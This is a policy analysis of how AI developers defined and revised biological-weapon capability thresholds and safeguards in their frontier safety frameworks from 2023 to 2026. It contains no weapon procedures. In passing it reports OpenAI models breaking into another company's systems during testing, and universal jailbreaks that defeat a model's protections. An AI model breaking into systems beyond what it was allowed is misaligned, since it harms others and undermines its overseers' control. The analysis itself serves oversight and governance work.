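# How AI developers redefined their biological risk thresholds, 2023 to 2025

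## What a biological risk threshold says and what depends on it

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR.

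Each framework centres on capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Besides biological risk, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set them for cyberattacks. All three companies' biological thresholds describe how much a model would have to help someone trying to make or use a weapon before the developer must add safeguards. Some of these thresholds also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which together with biological weapons are usually called CBRN.

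All three companies reworded their biological thresholds between 2023 and 2025, and Anthropic did so again in 2026. A difference of a few words can determine whether a company releases a model with ordinary precautions or much heavier ones.

### Why three companies wrote one

Anthropic was first, publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It modelled the policy loosely on the US biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASL) require stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Anthropic argued that the policy would give it a commercial motive to do safety work, because it would have to pause the training of stronger models if that work fell behind. It also hoped that rivals who adopted the same system would join a "race to the top". It credited the approach to ARC Evals, now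 called METR.

Politics also played a part, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. OpenAI's October 2023 update for the UK AI Safety Summit linked those commitments to a framework then in development. When OpenAI (2023) published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December, it described the document as another way of meeting the commitments and said that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had fallen far short of what was needed. In Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, Aleksander Madry, who led the four-person team behind the framework, said he hoped that other companies would do something similar and that regulators might borrow from it.

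Google DeepMind became the third company to publish a framework of this kind on 17 May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit each agreed to publish one.

All three companies wrote their thresholds for models that did not yet exist. Anthropic judged that current language models, including its own, were at ASL-2, the level for systems whose weapons information is too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine provides. Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks as beyond the capabilities of present-day models. OpenAI called its risk levels speculative. Each company also said it expected to revise its text, so a revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith, though it may still be a poor revision.

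### How a threshold leads to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which kept only two thresholds, High and Critical, shows most clearly how a written threshold changes the way a company handles a model.

OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how a given capability could lead to severe harm, and bases the threshold on it. It then runs automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. For biology, the tests cover five broad stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it, and they treat the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

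The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group may conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it may ask for a "deep dive", such as probing by human experts or a laboratory study. The following sections call its published finding a verdict. If the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

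Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same structure but uses different terms. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). The company sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full round of testing. A model that reaches a CCL needs a safety case before general release. The safety case argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, in a form that people outside the project can assess. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* made the link between thresholds and safeguards explicit by pairing "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards".

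Tests for a biological risk threshold measure proxies, and people then judge whether the results imply that a model has crossed it. Nobody tests the threshold directly, because that would mean watching a beginner build a weapon. Even an uplift trial, which compares people working with a model to people working without one, uses harmless substitute tasks.

### Six parts of one sentence

Any biological threshold can be broken into six parts: who gets the help, how much help, with which stages of an attack, towards which weapon, against which baseline, and with what scale of harm. An invented example has all six:

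> The model gives a person with basic biology training substantial help, beyond what the internet offered in 2023, in producing and releasing a known biological agent that could kill thousands of people.

The "bar" in the table below is how capable a model must be before this sentence is true of it. When the bar rises, safeguards come later. Each row changes one of the six parts and keeps the other five the same.

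| Part | Original words | New words | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | a person with basic biology training | a person with no training | Rises |
| How much help | substantial help | any help | Falls |
| Which stages | producing and releasing | producing or releasing | Falls |
| Which weapon | a known biological agent | a newly designed biological agent | Rises |
| Baseline | the internet of 2023 | today's internet and today's AI models | Rises |
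| Scale of harm | thousands of people | dozens of people | Falls |

The person with basic training is a novice, meaning someone with a technical grounding but no specialist knowledge of weapons, though each company defines the term slightly differently. Replacing the novice with an untrained person makes the threshold harder to reach because the model must supply more of what the person lacks. Replacing the novice with an expert could make it easier or harder to reach. An expert who can nearly do the job already may need only a modest model to finish it, but a model has to be very good to add much to what an expert knows. The frameworks contain both views. In 2023 OpenAI ranked help for experts with known weapons below help for novices, whereas in March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold on help for moderately resourced state programmes and tied it to safeguards beyond those it already had.

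The amount of help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with a stated set of other resources, the baseline. A claim of uplift has no meaning without a baseline. Anthropic's first policy gave search engines and textbooks as examples of baseline resources. OpenAI's 2025 text uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's 2026 text uses a world without generative AI. All three exclude today's AI models from the baseline. This matters because if a company measured each new model against whatever was already on the market, last year's models would join the baseline every year. A long run of small improvements could then take a novice from helpless to dangerous without any single model crossing the threshold.

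The attack chain is the sequence of stages from idea to release that an attacker must complete. If a threshold joins two stages with "and", a model must be able to help with both to meet it, whereas "or" requires help with only one. The same logic applies to weapons. Adding "or a chemical agent" to the invented sentence would lower the bar by giving a model another way to meet it, even though the longer text would look more demanding.

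A known threat is a weapon agent that already exists, and a novel threat is one that somebody would have to design. A model can help with a known threat largely by explaining and troubleshooting work that others have done before, so the switch from known to novel threats in the table makes the threshold harder to reach.

In its 2025 text, OpenAI defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind has had two tiers since April 2026. The lower one, called a "tracked capability level", covers attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

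The six parts do not always appear together. OpenAI defines severe harm in a footnote, and Google DeepMind defines its baseline in one. If a company leaves a part out, the people who run the tests have to supply it, and two teams may supply it differently. Revisions also tend to change several parts at once. If a company replaced "substantial help" with "any help" and, in the same edit, "thousands" with "millions", the first change would lower the threshold and the second would raise it. Readers would need the tests to determine which effect was larger, because the wording doesn't show it.

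### Proof and consequences

Two companies could define a threshold in the same words, test the same model and still publish opposite conclusions because they use different standards of proof. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be and whether doubt counts for or against treating the threshold as crossed. One company may declare the threshold crossed only when its tests show that the model has reached it. Another may act as soon as it can no longer show that the model falls short, and so applies safeguards earlier.

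A 2026 example from OpenAI concerns cyberattacks rather than biology. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold, citing more evidence and additional tests.

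Anthropic had faced a similar doubt that February about its threshold for automated AI research, but reached the opposite decision, determining that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. It acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, rather than relying on that determination alone.

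The frameworks give outsiders little basis for holding a company to a particular standard of proof. OpenAI bases its verdicts on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Some looseness is probably unavoidable with tests this indirect, but it allows a company to change its standard of proof from one model to the next without editing its framework.

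The required safeguards also lie outside the threshold sentence, and they determine what a company must do once it judges that a model has reached the threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a model at High needs strong security and protection against misuse before release. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company can strengthen or weaken these requirements without changing the threshold. The 14 May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled people with access from within the company. By contrast, Google DeepMind raised the security it recommends at its CBRN threshold in April 2026, partly to guard against insiders.

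*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, welcomed the clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. It concluded that the framework was therefore not much of a commitment. The objection has force because "sufficiently minimize" is compatible with both strict and lenient standards.

Suppose a company reports that one model has not reached its biological threshold and that a later model has, or that it can no longer rule this out. What a reader should conclude about the danger depends on whether the threshold's wording, the standard of proof, or the model changed. If the later model is more capable, the danger may have grown. New wording or a new standard of proof can produce the same result with no change in what the model can do.

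### Versions and dates

A reader can tell these explanations apart only by comparing each verdict with the text in force on the day the company gave it. The dates below come from the companies' own documents and version lists.

| Date | Developer | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
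| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
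| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a revision matters for biology. Anthropic described version 2.1 as a minor update, but it added the threshold on state programmes. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Of the four smaller updates that followed, Anthropic lists a change to a biological threshold only for 3.3. The other three dealt mainly with automated AI research, external review and the handling of risk reports.

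OpenAI's entry will soon be out of date. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the April 2025 version for its Astra verdict.

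## Comparing OpenAI's wording of December 2023 and April 2025

OpenAI has written its biological thresholds twice, in December 2023 and in April 2025. Both versions place the test for novices at High. The 2025 version removed a lower level that concerned experts and an alternative way of reaching High that also concerned experts. OpenAI therefore did not move the threshold from experts to novices, although experts appear at three of the four levels in the older text and only novices appear at High in the newer one.

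### The two texts, level by level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) grouped biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category and graded it from Low to Critical. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower grades and narrowed the category to biological and chemical weapons. The table summarizes the definitions, with OpenAI's own words in quotation marks.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
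|---|---|---|
| Low | The model's information is about as useful for creating a CBRN threat as textbooks and search engines | No such level |
| Medium | The model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" that makes existing experts better able to create a known CBRN threat | No such level |
| High | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or its "meaningfully improved assistance" enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
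| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous" novel threat, or enables anyone at all to create a known CBRN threat, or can use equipment to make a regulated or novel CBRN threat with no human involved | The model enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous" novel threat, or can use equipment to make a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved |

OpenAI explained each 2023 level in a column beside the definitions. At Medium, a model might help experts find critical information faster or explain a step more flexibly than a textbook could. OpenAI considered the added risk limited because they already have the expertise and a professional reputation. Helping people with only basic training would enable far more people to make weapons. OpenAI said this called for "drastic action", especially for biological and chemical weapons, whose materials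 are easier to obtain.

OpenAI justified the expert alternative at High by arguing that even a weak novel threat was an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences would be much weaker or would not exist. At Critical, the novel threat had to be highly dangerous. OpenAI's example was a new agent comparable to those in the top risk class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An agent with such high mortality and easy transmission could kill millions.

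In 2023 the levels measured risk, and OpenAI planned to score each model twice, without safeguards and with them. The same model could be High before safeguards and Medium after. In 2025, High and Critical describe only what a model can do, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately. The 2025 thresholds are therefore best compared with the 2023 score without safeguards.

### Experts, novices and everyone else

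The changes are easier to see when the definitions are sorted by the person who gets the help.

| Who makes what | Level in 2023 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert, a known threat | Medium | None |
| An expert, a novel threat | High | None |
| An expert, a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
| A person with basic training, a known threat | High | High |
| A person with no training, a known threat | Critical | High |
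| The model and its equipment, with no human involved | Critical | Critical, for biological threats only |

Both versions would place a model at High if it could guide someone with basic training, such as a biology student, through making a known biological weapon, even if it offered specialists little help. They differ on a model that helps specialists design a new but weak agent and is of no use to students. This model would be at High under the 2023 wording. Under the 2025 wording, it would not reach any threshold, because it does not help novices and the agent is not dangerous enough for Critical.

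In December 2023, OpenAI's wording set Medium, High and Critical thresholds for how useful a model could be to experts. The April 2025 wording keeps only the Critical level for experts, so greater usefulness to experts alone no longer moves a model into a lower category first.

Help for untrained people moved from Critical in 2023 to High in 2025. A model that can guide someone with no training can presumably also guide someone with basic training, which meets the 2025 definition of High. In 2023, OpenAI had written that enabling anyone to create these weapons "would maximally extend accessibility". Under the 2025 text, a model could progress from helping biology students to helping the general public and stay at High.

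OpenAI also narrowed the clause on full automation from any CBRN threat in December 2023 to only biological threats in April 2025. A model that could make a chemical weapon without human help would therefore no longer reach Critical under that clause.

Taken literally, OpenAI's 2025 wording raised the threshold for Critical, because every model that meets the new definition would also have met the 2023 one, but some models that met the 2023 definition would not meet the new one. OpenAI also raised the threshold for High by removing the alternative criterion for experts. Whether it raised or lowered the threshold for novices depends on smaller changes in the wording.

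### The novice test, part by part

In December 2023, OpenAI defined a novice as someone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. The April 2025 definition is someone with "a basic relevant technical background", and OpenAI gave no example. OpenAI may well have meant the same kind of person both times, but without an example, one team of testers could recruit first-year students and another could recruit laboratory technicians, who need less help.

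OpenAI changed "meaningfully improved assistance" in December 2023 to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in April 2025. Counterfactual assistance is help that a person would not otherwise have had, so the new wording states a comparison that "improved" only implied. Neither version puts a number on "meaningful". Both also require the help to enable a novice to create the threat, so a model that only saves time for someone who would have succeeded anyway does not qualify.

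Both versions of the test concern creating a threat, and neither mentions releasing it. In 2025, OpenAI mentions use of the weapon only in the next column of its table, where it describes the associated risk as more likely and more frequent terror attacks by non-state actors.

The added word "known" probably excludes very little, because a model that could guide a novice through making something new could almost certainly guide the same novice through making something known. For novices, removing nuclear and radiological weapons from the category narrowed the test more than adding "known" did.

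In both documents, OpenAI defines the scale of harm separately from the threshold. In 2023 it defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". In 2025 it kept the dollar figure but replaced "many individuals" with thousands of people. The new wording gives testers a clearer idea of which known agents matter, although a team that had read "many" as hundreds would now have to exclude some smaller attacks.

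### Why the year 2021 matters

Of OpenAI's changes, the change in baseline is the most likely to affect a real decision about a novice. In 2023 OpenAI specified a baseline only for Low, which covered models no more useful than existing resources such as textbooks and search engines. For High, OpenAI required improved assistance but didn't specify what it had to improve on. The natural reading is textbooks and search engines, but "existing resources" could also include earlier AI models.

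In 2025 OpenAI fixed the comparison at "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. This makes the threshold easier to reach if testers had previously counted current AI models among the existing resources, but changes little if they had always compared the model with textbooks and search engines.

The word "unlimited", however, makes uplift slightly harder to show, because the imagined novice of 2021 has full use of everything then available. Convenience alone is therefore weak evidence of uplift, since a patient novice might have found the same material without the model.

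OpenAI used different baseline years for different risks. For AI that speeds up AI research, it measured the help its own researchers receive against their 2024 baseline. In his commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI's models would already have been very close to the High threshold for AI research if that baseline were 2021. By this comparison, the earlier baseline for biology looks like the more cautious choice.

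Fixing the baseline at 2021 creates a practical problem, because testers can no longer observe that baseline directly. People who take part in an experiment in 2026 have grown used to AI models, and the internet they search has changed too. The comparison with 2021 therefore relies more on estimation every year.

The fixed year applies only to the threshold. When OpenAI decides which safeguards are enough, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' releases already pose. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

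### The reasons OpenAI gave

According to its change log, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the two remaining levels as thresholds tied to specific commitments. The 2023 text largely supports OpenAI's reason for removing Low and Medium. It set Medium as the highest score, after safeguards, at which OpenAI could release a model, but "below High" expresses the same limit, and no special precaution began at Medium.

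Mowshowitz accepted that a case could be made for removing the Low and Medium levels, but he regretted the change because the levels had given outsiders a scale. He had used it to rate GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's model of November 2023, tentatively at 1.7 for CBRN, where 1 stood for Low and 4 for Critical. A finding that a model is "not High" now covers both a model that offers no useful help and one that gives specialists real help. The Medium level had given OpenAI a standard way to tell the public which of the two it had built.

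The second reason is what the remaining levels now mean. OpenAI now reserves High for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical for those that create a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". This explains why help to untrained people now ranks lower, since putting a known weapon in more hands increases an existing danger. It explains less well why OpenAI dropped the expert alternative from High. A weak novel agent fits neither level, because it is too new for High and too weak for Critical. OpenAI had valued it in 2023 as an early warning, but the new scheme does not provide for early warnings. The announcement does not mention the change. Mowshowitz cautioned readers not to rely on the framework's change log, which he called incomplete.

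OpenAI also introduced five criteria that a risk must meet before it tracks the capability behind it:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible way for the harm to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
- Net new: without frontier AI, that kind of attacker could not achieve the outcome, at that scale or that cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
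- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it after it starts.

OpenAI drew partly on a framework from Meta for its criteria, which it uses to choose whole categories, not individual levels. Still, the "net new" criterion offers the best argument for dropping Medium. If an expert could already make a known weapon with the tools of 2021, a model that helps the same expert make it again has not brought about a new outcome. For a novice who could not have made it, the outcome is new. The argument is weaker for specialists who lack practical knowledge of another field, because they might have failed in 2021 but could succeed with a model's help. Medium would have covered that case, while the 2025 text covers it only if the same model also helps novices.

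Mowshowitz objected mainly that the criteria limit the framework to dangers that can be named and measured in advance. This objection matters less for biology than for most subjects, because OpenAI has a fairly definite idea of what a biological attack would involve. But it does apply to the weak novel agent, because the reason to watch for one was that it might be the first sign of a danger too new to describe.

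### What readers found unclear

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the December 2023 framework but found it very vague in several places. Its Critical thresholds also seemed too high to him. In April 2025, he judged that OpenAI had "strengthened" the biological and chemical thresholds and that the definitions made more sense.

His second judgement is easier to defend than his first, because a named baseline and a restriction to known threats give testers a more definite question. But if a stronger threshold is one that more models would meet, the April text is weaker at Critical and, for help to experts, at High too. OpenAI raised the Critical threshold for biology, which by his own earlier standard was already too high in 2023.

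A more troublesome ambiguity is how many novices have to succeed. The commentary that faulted the 2025 framework for setting no level of assurance also pointed out that the High threshold might refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. If 10,000 people with a basic technical background tried to make a known agent with a model's help, 0.01% would be one person. A model would reach High early if one success were enough, but if most of them had to succeed, it could multiply the number of capable attackers many times without reaching the threshold.

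OpenAI's wording gives some support to both readings. Saying that a model "enables" novices to create a threat suggests that it works for the typical novice. But the risk OpenAI attaches to the threshold, more frequent attacks, depends on how many people succeed in total, and a small share of a large group can be a considerable number. The second reading fits the threshold's purpose better, since the attacks would come from the few novices who succeeded, however many others failed. That reading still doesn't specify what share of novices is too many.

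The "counterfactual" comparison leaves more room for interpretation. Some novices might have succeeded with the tools of 2021, so the threshold depends on how much a model raises their success rate. A rise from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000 triples the number of successful attackers, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds far more of them, though the danger would already have been serious without the model. OpenAI has not said whether "meaningful" refers to the ratio or to the difference.

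### The wording since April 2025

OpenAI has since repeated the disputed sentence without settling these questions. On 28 May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document has three tiers for CBRN risks, and Tiers 2 and 3 reproduce the 2025 High and Critical definitions almost word for word, including the 2021 baseline.

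OpenAI's example for Tier 2 is more concrete than the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance". It describes accurate, detailed information that a person could get by talking to a subject expert, that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, and that leads to successful troubleshooting. But the example describes the quality of the answers, whereas the threshold concerns what novices can do with them, and it includes no success rate. It also gives no date for the open internet, even though the baseline is 2021.

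Tier 1 again includes help for experts, but not as a separate level. It covers models with minimal advantage over public sources and models that provide minor uplift or lower barriers for experts, which combines Low and most of Medium from 2023. Its examples range from summaries of public information to step-by-step guidance, so a quite knowledgeable model can still belong to the bottom tier.

The legal document also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in property damage or losses. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. They now describe a dangerous model in almost the same way but use different scales of harm, so a team checking whether a minor known agent counts could get a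 different answer from each.

The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 could change all of this wording, though biological risk did not prompt it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named two developments behind its stronger safeguards: the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during testing, and signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI will involve outside organisations in the revision. In July, OpenAI dissolved the team that had been responsible for the framework.

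Earlier that month, OpenAI mentioned biology in passing when it said it had first published the framework "well before models approached" their present biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. That is a reason to revisit every threshold, but OpenAI did not propose any new biological wording.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify how it documents the safety of training runs. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, is organised around containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and protecting against misuse after release. The April 2025 definitions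 for biology still appear to be in force.

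## Comparing Anthropic's wording from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has rewritten or extended its biological thresholds four times, in versions 2.0, 2.1, 3.0 and 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its threshold for novices has changed little since October 2024, although in 2026 Anthropic added a minimum scale of harm and stopped stating a baseline. Anthropic added a threshold for more skilled attackers in March 2025 and has since replaced its definition twice.

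### Version 1.0 and the risk of catastrophe

Under Anthropic's September 2023 threshold, a model reached ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" by spreading existing capabilities to more people, lowering the cost of attacks or making new methods of attack possible. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model. The threshold covered cyberattacks as well as CBRN weapons, though the first tests Anthropic worked on were for biological weapons.

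Anthropic did not specify a type of user in its threshold, so helping either a student or a professor could meet it if the risk rose enough. Anthropic expected non-state attackers, such as terrorists and hackers, to benefit from AI first. It left states and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing to higher safety levels.

The model had to increase risk beyond that posed by existing resources such as search engines and textbooks, and this baseline could change. Anthropic wrote that a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. It excluded information from other companies' language models, because otherwise each company could excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to another's.

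A threshold of this kind is hard to apply because the risk of a catastrophe depends on much more than the model. Suppose a model made a thousand more people able to build a weapon. The risk would barely change if none of them wanted to, but it would rise a great deal if ten of them did. Testers can measure what people achieve with a model, but not how many people would want to use it for an attack.

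Version 1.0 was more a commitment to work out a biological threshold than a threshold testers could use, and Anthropic knew the work was unfinished. It planned to describe the most important attackers and attacks, then decide which capabilities would raise the risk past an acceptable level, and only then design tests. It warned of disagreement at every step, including over how large an increase in risk would be meaningful.

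### Version 2.0 and the novice

In October 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold from how much a model raised the risk to whether it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic gave an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background.

In an appendix, Anthropic explained that it would judge this by comparing what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. The appendix joined the stages of an attack with "or" where the main table had "and", so the two versions of the threshold differ in how much of an attack a model must support.

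By defining the threshold in terms of help to novices, Anthropic gave its testers a much more definite question, but it also made the threshold harder to reach for a model that is useful only to experts. Under version 1.0, a model could reach ASL-3 by giving a skilled terrorist group a new method of attack. Under version 2.0, the same model would not reach the CBRN threshold unless it also helped people with basic training. Anthropic said it was working on further thresholds, but for the next five and a half months it had no biological threshold for help to experts.

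The required amount of help remained vague. Anthropic used "significantly" in the policy and "meaningfully assist" in its announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, without giving a number for either. The one-year time limit defines the threshold more precisely, because it determines when saving time counts as a new ability. For example, a novice who would need three years to make a weapon with the internet of 2023, but ten months with the model, could succeed within the year only by using the model, so the model would have provided a new ability. If the novice would need eleven months without the model and three months with it, the model would only make the work quicker.

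Anthropic also fixed the baseline at 2023, which keeps the bar from rising over time. Under version 1.0, a model could fall back to ASL-2 as dangerous information spread. Anthropic said it chose the 2023 baseline to see how much risk current models were creating, and it admitted that the comparison is hard to make in practice. It did not say whether "online resources" included the chatbots already available online in 2023. In version 1.0, it had explicitly excluded other companies' models.

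Anthropic also narrowed the threshold in one way and broadened it in another. It moved cyberattacks to a separate list of capabilities to watch, so they were no longer a way to reach the threshold. It also left out any scale of harm. The policy as a whole still concerned catastrophes, but read literally, the CBRN threshold now included a weapon that could kill only dozens of people, which version 1.0 would have excluded.

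Anthropic justified the threshold itself by saying that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, with no clear prospect of better defences to offset it. The change log describes eleven notable changes, but the new CBRN wording is not among them.

The published sentence was only part of the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic said it was unsure how to choose a specific cut-off, so it kept a confidential list of CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Keeping the list secret is reasonable, since an attacker could learn from it which kinds of help matter most. But Anthropic could also make the threshold stricter or looser in practice by editing the list, and nobody outside would see any change in the policy.

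### CBRN-3 and CBRN-4

Version 2.1, released in March 2025, named the novice threshold CBRN-3 and added CBRN-4. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" that have their own expert teams. Anthropic's examples of such uplift were designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes and dramatically lowering technical barriers.

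The appendix adds a definition that is more specific and, in one respect, harder to meet. Anthropic wrote that it currently defined CBRN-4 as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a "world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". A model that halved the time a state programme needed for one difficult process would meet the main definition, because it greatly speeds up existing work, but it would meet the appendix's definition only if the time saved also brought a junior team close to world class. The appendix's definition also concerns only biology, although the threshold covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

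CBRN-4 does not specify a baseline, time limit or scale of harm. It covers developing weapons but does not mention using them. The missing baseline matters less than it would in a threshold about novices, because the main comparison is between a team's present abilities and those of a world-class team. Testers still have to decide, however, whether the team already uses other AI models.

Adding CBRN-4 made help to experts a separate concern again, at a higher level than in 2023, and did not change how hard CBRN-3 was to reach. Anthropic said the update was meant to clarify which capabilities would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. In version 1.0, Anthropic had guessed that the next level might begin when AI became the main source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons, or when releasing a model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. CBRN-4 replaced that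 guess about the state of the world with a description of what a team could do, much as version 2.0 had described what a novice could do.

Anthropic changed the label of CBRN-3 but not its definition. The sentence in the main table, the longer definition in the appendix and the two footnotes explaining that definition are identical in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The published wording of CBRN-3 therefore cannot explain any difference between Anthropic's verdicts on two models from October 2024 to the end of version 2.2. Changes to the confidential list might, because Anthropic said it would keep the list up to date.

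In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic changed the scope of its security standard but left both CBRN thresholds unchanged. The change log still helps in interpreting CBRN-3, because it describes the danger Anthropic had in mind, which was large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, most likely through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's protections across many kinds of request). This suggests that Anthropic was considering how many attackers a model might create in total, not only whether it would help one typical graduate. The CBRN-3 definition gives no success rate, so, like OpenAI's High threshold, it leaves unclear how many novices have to succeed.

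Anthropic also wrote, in a document interpreting the standard for its ASL-3 safeguards, that AI's ability to help individuals create or obtain and deploy CBRN weapons was still uncertain and "not yet empirically established", and that it could not quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics. This uncertainty is a reason to treat the CBRN-3 threshold as a precaution, and it helps explain why Anthropic never replaced "significantly" with a figure.

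### The 2026 rewrite and the novice

Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with two new thresholds, for "non-novel" and "novel" production of chemical and biological weapons. The policy gives them no short names, but Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Version 3.1 (April 2026) kept their wording unchanged.

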